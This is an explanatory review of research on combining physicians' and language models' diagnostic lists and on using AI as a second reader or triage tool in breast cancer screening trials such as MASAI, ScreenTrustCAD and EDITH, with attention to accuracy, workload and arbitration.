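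Individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases. Pooling lists from two people raised this to about 75%, from five to about 80%, and from nine to 85.6%. More than half of the gain from a group of nine came from adding the second person. A second person can contribute new diagnoses to a pooled list, whereas a second voter in a yes-or-no vote can only agree or create a tie.

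Some of this gain could come from the pooled lists being longer, because individuals could enter just one diagnosis. Barnett and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which each person contributed one diagnosis and only the top pooled answer counted. Groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

The same study compared groups of nonspecialists with individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. The 54 specialists, who worked through 166 cases, were right 66.3% of the time. Pairs of nonspecialists were right 77.7% of the time and groups of nine 85.5%. But individuals from other fields were right 63.9% of the time, so the specialists had little advantage on these cases. The comparison mostly shows again that two people do better than one. It is weak evidence that two general doctors could replace a cardiologist, who would also choose the tests and examine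 the patient.

### Matching diagnoses automatically

In Barnett's study, one of the researchers compared the answers with the correct diagnosis by hand. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, point out that this merged synonyms of the correct diagnosis but left synonyms of wrong ones separate. The points for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would be added together if that diagnosis was correct but counted separately if it was wrong, which gave the right answer an unfair advantage. The procedure also can't work for a new patient, whose correct diagnosis nobody knows yet.

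Their replacement was software that standardises spelling, plurals and acronyms, then looks for a SNOMED CT entry with exactly the same words. SNOMED CT stores synonyms, so "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" lead to the same code. "Sleep apnea" leads to a different code because it is a broader condition. When a phrase fits more than one code, the software chooses a disorder over, for example, a description of abnormal tissue.

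Kurvers and colleagues applied this to the same 1,572 cases and could match the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of them. They discarded about one in seven of people's diagnoses for those cases because the software found no exact match. For each case, they formed every possible group from the ten people and tried the three scoring rules in the table above. With the 1/r rule, the right diagnosis was in the top three for 46% of individuals and 76% of groups of ten. The 1/r² rule did about as well. Equal points also improved on individuals but generally did worse than the other two rules, because people's first choices were much more likely to be right than their later ones. Barnett and colleagues had found the same. When only the top answer of a group of nine counted, the 1/r rule was right in 70.3% of cases and equal points in 62.3%.

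Pooling still helped after the unfair advantage was removed. But individual accuracy was much lower than Barnett's 62.5%, probably because an answer had to match the exact concept. A doctor who wrote "sleep apnea" for a patient with obstructive sleep apnoea was marked wrong. When the researchers also accepted the next broader or next narrower concept, accuracy rose considerably at every group size. Larger groups may therefore do better partly because someone in them is more likely to use the exact term. This part of the benefit matters less to patients, because a slightly broader or narrower diagnosis may well lead to the same treatment.

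### Pooling language models without doctors

A pool can also consist entirely of language models. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (Barabucci, Shia and colleagues, 2024) gave 200 of the Human Dx cases to four models and asked each for up to five diagnoses. The study combined the lists with the 1/r rule and equal weights, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top five.

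| Models | Right diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| Cohere Command | 39.5% |
| Meta Llama 2 | 58.5% |
| Google PaLM 2 | 66.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Command | 79.0% |
| The three models without GPT-4 | 70.0% |
| All four | 78.0% |

Barabucci and colleagues emphasise the averages, which rise from 59.0% for single models to 75.3% for groups of three. A hospital would not pick a model at random, so a more useful comparison is with GPT-4 alone, over which pooling all four models gained 6 points, or 12 cases out of 200. Adding a weak model did not always help. Adding Command to PaLM 2 lowered the score slightly, to 64.5%, although adding it to GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gained four cases. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

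Barabucci and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that a plausible diagnosis tends to appear on several models' lists, whereas one that a model invents is likely to appear only on that model's list. This works as long as the models make different mistakes. In a larger comparison on 2,133 Human Dx cases, Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a doctor.

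The larger comparison used GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2. Claude 3 Opus was the best single model, with the right diagnosis in its top five in 65.0% of cases and in first place in 48.7%. Pooling all five models raised the top-five figure to 71.8% but left the first-place figure about the same, at 48.2%. Most of the improvement came from adding GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, which raised the top-five figure to 69.8%, and the other three models added only 2 percentage points. Pooling would therefore help a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to think through, but a doctor who wants a single answer could use the best model alone.

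### Physicians and language models together

The final version of that work, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), is the main test of mixed groups. It combined the five models' lists with 40,762 lists from about 3,700 physicians, more than half of them residents (doctors still in training). It tested mixed groups on the 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had solved.

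Their software matched diagnoses to SNOMED CT much as in the 2023 study, but kept phrases without an exact match. It converted each of these phrases into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and chose the closest concept. The researchers tested this method on phrases that did have an exact match, and it chose the same code 99.4% of the time. Those phrases were the easy ones, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method gets difficult phrases wrong.

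The researchers learned the weights from one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, averaging over 50 such runs. Every member of a group starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, the weights change as follows:

new weight = old weight + s · (n − S) / n

Here n is the size of the group, S is the number of members who were right, and s is 1 for a member who was right and 0 for one who was wrong. In a group of two doctors and a model, if only the model is right, its weight rises by 2/3. If the model and one doctor are right, their weights each rise by 1/3. If all three are right, nothing changes. The rule favours members who are right when others are wrong, which plain accuracy does not measure. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had solved only a few cases. Learned weights usually did better than equal ones, but even with equal weights,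 mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and models.

A single physician had the right diagnosis in their top five in 51% of cases. Five pooled physicians had it in 78%, and the five pooled models in about 72%. Adding a language model improved accuracy for single physicians and for groups of up to five. Adding a physician also improved the accuracy of every model, including those that were better than the average physician. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest.

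A physician and one of the two best models were more accurate than two physicians, and this held for larger groups too. Replacing one physician with a good model therefore saved a doctor's time and improved the list of diagnoses. This comparison is the most useful one for a hospital deciding how many clinicians to involve, because it keeps the size of the group the same. Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average physician, also generally helped a little when it joined a group, but that is a weaker result because it added an opinion without replacing a doctor's.

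The table shows how often one side listed the right diagnosis in its top five when the other missed it. The ranges cover the five models.

| | One physician | Five physicians pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the right diagnosis | 49% | 22% |
| Had it in cases that a model missed | 30–38% | 55–65% |
| Missed it, but a model had it (share of their misses) | 31–51% | 17–32% |

Zöller and colleagues conclude that humans and models make different kinds of errors. Physicians and models do tend to choose different wrong diagnoses, but they also tend to miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. A physician found the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. If their errors were independent, these rates would be the same. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, so the right diagnosis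 could still rank above the wrong ones when their lists were pooled.

A pooled list can't contain a diagnosis that nobody named, so these figures also set an upper limit on what pooling can achieve. The best model found the right diagnosis in about 66% of cases, and adding one physician could raise this to at most 76%. A group of five physicians found it in 78%, and adding the most complementary model could raise this to at most 85%. The actual gains must be somewhat smaller, because a diagnosis near the bottom of one member's list may not make the pooled top five.

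Collecting five physicians' lists for every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest starting with one physician and a pool of models, and asking further physicians only if the two disagree or the physician is unsure. This would extend the hybrid confirmation tree to open questions, but it requires defining agreement. In the example above, Doctor A and the model ranked different diagnoses first but both ranked histoplasmosis second. Doctor B would be consulted if agreement required the same first choice, but might not be if a shared diagnosis were enough.

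### From written cases to patients

All four studies used Human Dx cases. Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed Barnett's cases, and Barabucci and colleagues drew their 200 from the same set, so the results are not independent confirmations. Human Dx also had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the 13 researchers on the Zöller study had a financial stake in Human Dx, advised it or had worked for it.

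The cases are short written summaries that colleagues chose partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues think this favours interesting cases over the routine ones that fill most clinics, and that the gains are therefore probably an upper limit on what pooling could achieve in practice. A written case also contains findings that someone has already collected. In a clinic, a doctor who doesn't think of histoplasmosis may never ask about building work, and then neither a colleague nor a model would see the clue.

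In all four studies, researchers combined the answers afterwards, and no doctor used a pooled list to treat a patient. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked with AI, but they saw one model's analysis rather than a pooled list. Doctors given a pooled list might ignore it, as people often do with good advice, or order tests for all five diseases on it. The accuracy measure also penalises a missed blood clot in the lungs no more than missed bronchitis.

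### Whether doctors still add to newer models

The language models in these studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A stronger model leaves fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. For the best model in the 2025 article, only the model had the right diagnosis in about 25% of cases and only the physician did in about 10%, a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 1. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, a preprint on diagnosis from medical images and short descriptions, reports a ratio of 15.4 to 1 for Anthropic's later Claude 3.7. The tasks and scoring differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. But at 15 to 1, giving the doctor as much weight as the model would probably replace more right answers than wrong ones.

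The preprint also found little agreement between models and physicians beyond what chance would produce. This alone doesn't mean pooling would help, because two judges can disagree often when one of them is usually wrong, and then their disagreements contain few useful corrections.

Some evidence suggests that doctors still helped in 2025. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which pooled input from clinicians improved how models ranked diagnoses in complex cases. The study covered a limited number of cases, and it gave the clinicians' input to the models as guidance rather than adding up independent lists. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models copying the clinicians, as when Lopez and colleagues gave models an expert's notes.

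These results don't show whether adding a doctor's list would still improve the strongest current models, and that may depend on how a hospital uses the combined list. If it acts on the top diagnosis alone, a less accurate doctor can push a right answer out of first place. If it uses a list of five, it could keep the model's first four diagnoses and add the doctor's first choice. That loses a right answer only when the model had ranked it fifth, which was rare even for Claude 3 Opus, whose accuracy rose only about 3 points when its list was lengthened from three diagnoses to five.

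## Replacing the second reader of a mammogram with AI

Pooling adds a model's opinion to those of doctors. In a breast screening programme with double reading, AI could instead replace one of the two readers. One radiologist and the AI then read each scan separately, and people arbitrate when the two disagree.

### The pathway with one human reader

In the example of the 56-year-old woman with the faint specks, radiologist A clears her mammogram and the AI flags it, so it goes to arbitration. If the AI had also cleared it, she would have received a normal result after only one person had looked at the images.

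This arrangement resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, except that English arbitrators see the earlier readers' opinions, which here include the AI's marks. Google's system can read only mammograms with exactly four standard images, so women with breast implants or extra images still need two human readers.

### Readings saved and arbitrations added

Replacing the second reader with AI saves one human reading per mammogram, but the AI and the first reader disagree more often than two human readers do, which adds arbitrations. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, counted readings and arbitrations at two London centres. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, and centre 2 arbitrates every case that either reader flags. The table gives their counts per 1,000 mammograms and, like them, treats one arbitration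 as equivalent to five readings.

| Per 1,000 mammograms | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, one person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, one person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Arbitrations | 39 | 94 | 113 | 138 |
| Arbitrations, in equivalent readings | 195 | 470 | 565 | 690 |
| Total work | 2,195 | 1,470 | 2,565 | 1,690 |

At centre 1, the AI saves 1,000 readings but adds 55 arbitrations, which take as long as 275 readings. The net saving is 725 readings, or 33% of the original work. At centre 2, it adds only 25 arbitrations and saves 34%. Human readers there already flagged more women, presumably because they knew a panel would check every flag, so the AI had fewer new cases to add.

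Warren and colleagues report larger savings, of 36% and 44%. These figures come from dividing the time saved by the time for the two initial readings alone, which leaves out the arbitrations that double reading already needs. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, calls them reductions in the overall time readers spend, which overstates the benefit. The savings in the table are also slightly too high, because the AI's entry criteria ruled out 8.7% of the women. If these women have two human readers and as many arbitrations as before, the savings fall to about 30% and 31%.

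The result also depends on how long an arbitration takes. The factor of five comes from Khoo and colleagues, who in 2005 measured an average of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading. If an arbitration took as long as ten readings, the savings would be 19% and 24%. If it took as long as about 18 readings, the savings at centre 1 would disappear.

Replacing the second reader with AI may also save time for some staff but add work for others. In some services, radiographers read mammograms but don't arbitrate. If such a service had centre 1's figures, it would free up radiographers' time but more than double its arbitrators' work.

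### Google's system compared with the first reader

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on old mammograms from five NHS services. It appeared alongside Warren's paper in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026, and both research teams included Google employees. The analysis covered 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and included every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

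| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

These sensitivities are low because 789 of the 2,001 cancers were found only at the next screen, about three years later. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for the cancers that the service found at the time.

The researchers used a noninferiority test, which checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 5 percentage points. The AI met this standard for specificity, and its sensitivity was significantly better. For every 1,000 women, it flagged about ten more than the first reader did, and about two of those ten had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period.

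On women's first mammograms, the AI flagged fewer women than the first reader did (7.1% compared with 11.8%) and found at least as many cancers. On later mammograms, it flagged more women than the human reader did, probably because radiologists can compare a new mammogram with the previous one and the AI can't.

The AI also flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers. But it marked the precise site of the cancer in only 58% of these women, so it may have flagged the others because of something other than the cancer. Choosing women at random, at the AI's false alarm rate, would flag about 6% of those with interval cancers.

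Kelly and colleagues then calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI at all five services would cut human readings by 46.4%, raise arbitrations by 60.3% and cut total reading time by 32.1%, which is close to the savings in the table above. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which probably reduced disagreements between human readers and would make the rise in arbitrations look larger.

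Cancer detection also rose by 17.7% or more in the calculation, but this counted every cancer that reached arbitration or further tests as detected. A cancer that the AI flags is found early only if the arbitrators recall the woman, and old mammograms can't show whether they would.

### Live use and the AI's threshold

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background on 9,266 mammograms at 12 London screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. They wanted to check whether the system worked technically and whether its threshold still suited the women being screened and the machines in use in 2023.

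The AI's initial threshold for flagging women was too low at both services. The researchers wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. In the first weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both services. This only just met the target at the first service, and at the second the AI still flagged 5.3 percentage points more women than first readers did.

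The original threshold was based on images from 2016, and the X-ray equipment had changed since then. In the older data, the AI flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from one model of machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. By the arithmetic above, every additional 1% of women whom the AI sends to arbitration uses up 5% of the readings it saves, so a rise of this size would use up nearly a quarter of them.

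The AI finished a reading in 17.7 minutes, while the first human reader took about two days. O'Hare's article describes this as a significant time saving, but in this pathway a woman's result still has to wait for the human reader.

### Arbitration with and without AI

Earlier studies of old mammograms had to estimate what arbitrators would have decided, and their results differed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one radiologist with AI in an Australian cohort cut reading volume by 41.4% but slightly reduced cancer detection. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* used data from the state of Victoria to simulate AI as a second reader or as a filter for high-confidence cases, and found that sensitivity rose by 1.9% to 2.5%.

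Warren and colleagues used human arbitrators. They had usable data for 45,602 of 50,000 women from two London centres. The cancer counts suggest that these were largely the same women as at two of Kelly's five services, so the two papers are not independent. The total of 175,000 women in O'Hare's article probably counts 50,000 of them twice.

For each woman, the researchers paired the first reader's original decision with either the second reader's original decision or the AI's. They applied each centre's own rule to determine which cases needed arbitration. With two human readers, 3,449 mammograms (7.6%) needed it, compared with 5,283 (11.6%) with the AI. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, carried out all 8,732 arbitrations afresh.

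After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. The AI pathway was therefore noninferior on both measures, with results well inside the 5-point margin. That margin is very generous for specificity, because a 5-point drop would more than double the number of false alarms. Warren and colleagues accept that a future study could set a smaller one.

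The next table shows what arbitration did to each group of women.

| Share of women | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled after arbitration | One person and AI: flagged | One person and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
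| No cancer (about 45,000) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

(The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the service could find these cancers only if one of the original readers had flagged them.)

Before arbitration, the pathway with the AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of this advantage and most of the additional false alarms, so the two pathways ended up with almost the same results.

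The arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. Of these 93 cancers, the original service had found 13 at the time, 28 became interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen. The arbitrators also cleared 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged.

Recalling everyone the AI flagged is not a realistic remedy. It would have meant recalling 2,400 more women, only about one in 26 of whom would have had a cancer diagnosis within the 39 months. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, while the English standard for women who have been screened before is below 4%.

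More worryingly, the arbitrators were poor at telling the later cancers from false alarms. Based on the AI's sensitivity and the number of overruled cases, the pathway recalled an estimated 24% of the AI-flagged women whose cancers appeared later, compared with 26% of the healthy women whom the AI flagged. It recalled about 96% of the AI-flagged women whose cancers were found at the same screen. The arbitrators were very good at recognising a correct flag when the cancer was visible enough for the service to have found it, but had no measurable ability to do so for the later cancers. Telling them to trust the AI more would change their response bias without improving their discrimination, so it would add false alarms at the same rate as later cancers.

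Some of the 93 cases may not have been mistakes by the arbitrators. Specialists had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. When the arbitrators cleared these 36 women, they correctly rejected a harmless spot, but the study's scoring counts this as overruling a correct AI. In 24 other women the AI had marked only the cancer, in 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in the remaining four it had found one cancer but missed another.

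Arbitrators also miss cancers when no AI is involved. When both original readers were human, the study's arbitrators cleared 7.4% of the women whose cancers the real service had found. They knew that no patient's care depended on their answers, which may have made them less cautious.

### What the arbitrators could see

Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any mammogram from the previous screen. They then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's output together. When both original readers were human, the notes included both opinions, often with a sketch of the suspicious area. The AI's output was a copy of the images with boxes around the areas it flagged as suspicious.

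The AI showed arbitrators a box around each area that scored above its threshold, but not the score itself. A box that barely passed therefore looked the same as one the AI rated as almost certainly cancer. The AI also gave no reason for flagging an area and did not indicate whether it had found a lump or a cluster of specks. Arbitrators can usually find out why a human reader was worried, but the AI gave them only a location to check.

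However, the arbitrators could use earlier mammograms, which the AI could not. Of the 93 women with overruled cancers, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with 51% of all women in the AI pathway's arbitrations. In about two thirds of the overruled cancers with earlier images, the arbitrators said that those images had changed their decision. This was sensible, because an area that looks the same as three years ago is usually harmless. But they said the same about 60% of all the AI pathway's arbitrations with earlier images, so their use of these images doesn't explain much about the overruled cancers in particular.

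Boxes in the wrong place may have contributed to the overruling. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 such boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An arbitrator who sees that one box is wrong may well take the others less seriously.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (the white specks in our example). If the AI put a box around the specks, the arbitrators would know from experience that such boxes are often false alarms, but they would not know whether this one was.

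Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, letting the AI use earlier mammograms, and giving arbitrators feedback on how cases turned out. Another suggestion is to recall women with very high AI scores without arbitration. That would help only if the AI had scored the overruled cancers higher than most of its false alarms. The study did not vary what the arbitrators saw, so it can't show which of these changes would work.

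### ScreenTrustCAD

A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, had already tested replacing the second reader with AI in a working service, with arbitrators who could see the AI's scores. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports its results. The trial included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022.

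Two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit read every mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's answer or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. They could see the AI's overall score for the examination and its outline and score for each suspicious area.

Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion. They did not need to divide the women into groups.

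| Initial readers | Cancers found | Relative to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

Of the 269 cancers, 19 were initially flagged only by the AI and 8 only by the second radiologist. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by 11. All the AI combinations were noninferior to two radiologists, although the noninferiority margin allowed them to find up to 15% fewer cancers.

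"AI alone" refers only to the initial reading. Two radiologists still discussed every woman the AI flagged, so the result does not show that AI can recall women without human involvement. It suggests that AI could clear women without any human reading their mammograms, and that screening would still find about as many cancers. But the trial counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, so it could not show how many of the women cleared by all three readers later developed interval cancers.

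The comparison with ordinary double reading is also imperfect, because the radiologists in the discussion could see the AI's scores even when only a human reader had flagged the woman. Colleagues therefore had the AI's help in settling the two radiologists' disputed cases, and without it double reading might have found more or fewer than 250 cancers. Lunit helped fund the trial, and all the mammograms came from one make of machine.

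Warren's arbitrators, who saw no scores, recalled about 3% more women with cancer in the AI pathway than in the human one, similar to the 4% gain in Stockholm. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of showing scores, but there is no sign in the results that it is large.

### The EDITH trial

Neither study randomly assigned women to be screened with or without AI. A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is meant to do so. The government announced it in February 2025, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists the first enrolment as 1 May 2026, more than a year later.

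The entry listed the trial as not yet recruiting in April 2026 and as recruiting by July. Nobody had edited it since November 2025, so the status may have changed automatically on the planned date. The entry gives no results, and enrolment is due to continue until November 2028.

The plan is to include 660,000 women at about 30 English centres. Each clinic day will be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements: ordinary double reading, AI as a replacement for the second reader, or an AI score that determines whether one or two people read the mammogram. Women whose mammograms the AI can't read will have two human readers but still count in their assigned group, so the results will include this extra work, which is easy to leave out of a calculation.

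EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will consider the gain in detection clinically meaningful only if an AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, and it may add no more than two recalls per 1,000. They took the detection target from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI score set the number of readers. That is a demanding target for replacing the second reader, which produced a net gain of about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustCAD. Warren's arbitrators also recalled about 0.2 more women with cancer per 1,000 in the AI pathway. If EDITH produces the same result, replacing the second reader will miss the detection target even if it saves a third of the reading time. The case for it would then rest on workload and cost, which the trial will also measure.

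The government's announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, says the technology enables one specialist to do what now takes two. In Warren's study, that was true of the 88% of AI-readable mammograms that did not go to arbitration. The other 12% needed the first reader and then two arbitrators. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist, worked on both *Nature Cancer* papers and is a scientific contact for EDITH. She says in O'Hare's article that the arbitration results will help determine how the trial handles cases that a person would clear and the AI would recall.

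## Letting an AI score set how many clinicians read a case

In one of EDITH's three arrangements, an AI score determines whether one or two people read a mammogram. In ordinary double reading, two people read every scan. Almost all scans are normal, so most second readings go to women without cancer. If an AI system can rank scans by risk, a screening service can move readers from the lowest-risk scans to the highest-risk ones. It could even leave the lowest-risk scans without a human reader.

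### When another reading is worth its cost

A service that works this way should add a reader as long as the expected harm averted is greater than the cost of the reading:

p · g · H > c

Here p is the probability that a woman with this score has cancer, and g is the probability that the extra reader finds a cancer that would otherwise go unnoticed. H is the harm averted by finding it now, and c is the cost of one reading. (A fuller version would add the expected harm from the reader's false alarms to c.)

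H and c are hard to measure in the same units, but the rule can be restated in terms of readings. Finding one more cancer takes 1/(p · g) readings, and the extra reader is worthwhile if that number is below H/c, the most readings the service would accept to find one more cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides real figures for p. Its AI system scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, radiologists found 6 cancers in the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, 30 in the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 in the 2,875 with a score of 10. Suppose a first reader finds 80% of cancers and a second reader finds another 10%.

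| AI score | Probability of cancer | Readings per cancer found by a first reader | Readings per extra cancer found by a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.025% | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 8–9 | 0.59% | 210 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 8% | 16 | 125 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a reader does 50 readings an hour. At that speed, a second reader would need 800 hours to find one more cancer among the low-risk scans and two and a half hours to find one more among the high-risk scans.

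Current practice gives some idea of the limit, H/c. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Programmes that use double reading evidently consider this worthwhile. With a limit of 2,300, a low-risk scan gets no reader, because even the first reader would need 5,000 readings per cancer, and a high-risk scan gets two. A scan with a score of 8 or 9 also gets two, but it would get only one if second readers found another 7% of cancers instead of 10%, because they would then need 2,400 readings for each extra cancer.

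MASAI did not follow this rule exactly, because it gave one reader to every scan with a score below 10. A service willing to use 5,000 readings to find one cancer in the lowest group should also be willing to use 1,700 to find one in the middle group. But having a radiologist read every scan has other benefits. Lång and colleagues describe leaving the final decision to radiologists as a practical way to meet legal requirements. Radiologists can also consider lumps that women have reported, which were the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

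### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part.

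In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

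The final results, on interval cancers, come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI score sets the number of readers | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
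| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings. The readings include meetings, each apparently counted as two readings. If each meeting counts as five, as in the London study by Warren and colleagues, the reduction is about 42%. The reduction was 33% at the first centre in that study, where AI replaced the second reader. It was smaller there mainly because replacing the second reader more than doubled the number of disputed cases, while the number of meetings in MASAI hardly changed (2,023 with AI and 1,958 without).

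The trial primarily tested whether interval cancers would increase, and they did not. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just inside the trial's noninferiority margin, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the AI arrangement does not cause many more interval cancers, but only weak evidence that it prevents any.

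The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the other group. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. In total, the AI group had about 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with the disease. Apart from chance, there are two explanations, both of which raise sensitivity. Screening may have found some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screen, which is probably good for the women, and it may have found some that would never have caused harm.

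The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 21 were DCIS, which is non-invasive, and none of these were low-grade, the kind least likely to progress. If the AI is mainly finding cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

MASAI tested several changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the AI group, the number of readers was different, and radiologists saw the scores and could use the marks. All the readings took place at one unit, with one make of X-ray machine. Radiologists may also have needed time to learn the system. Detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this difference may reflect learning and growing trust, but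 it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### The PRAIM study

In Germany's PRAIM study, AI influenced how radiologists read mammograms, but two radiologists still read every one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists could use their usual image viewer or one from the company Vara, whose AI system offered two kinds of help.

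The first was a "normal" tag on the roughly 57% of scans that the AI rated as least suspicious. The second was a safety net for the 1.5% that it rated as most suspicious. Radiologists read these without any hint from the AI. If they judged a scan unsuspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious area and asked them to confirm or change their answer. In the AI group, alerts appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their answer for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some.

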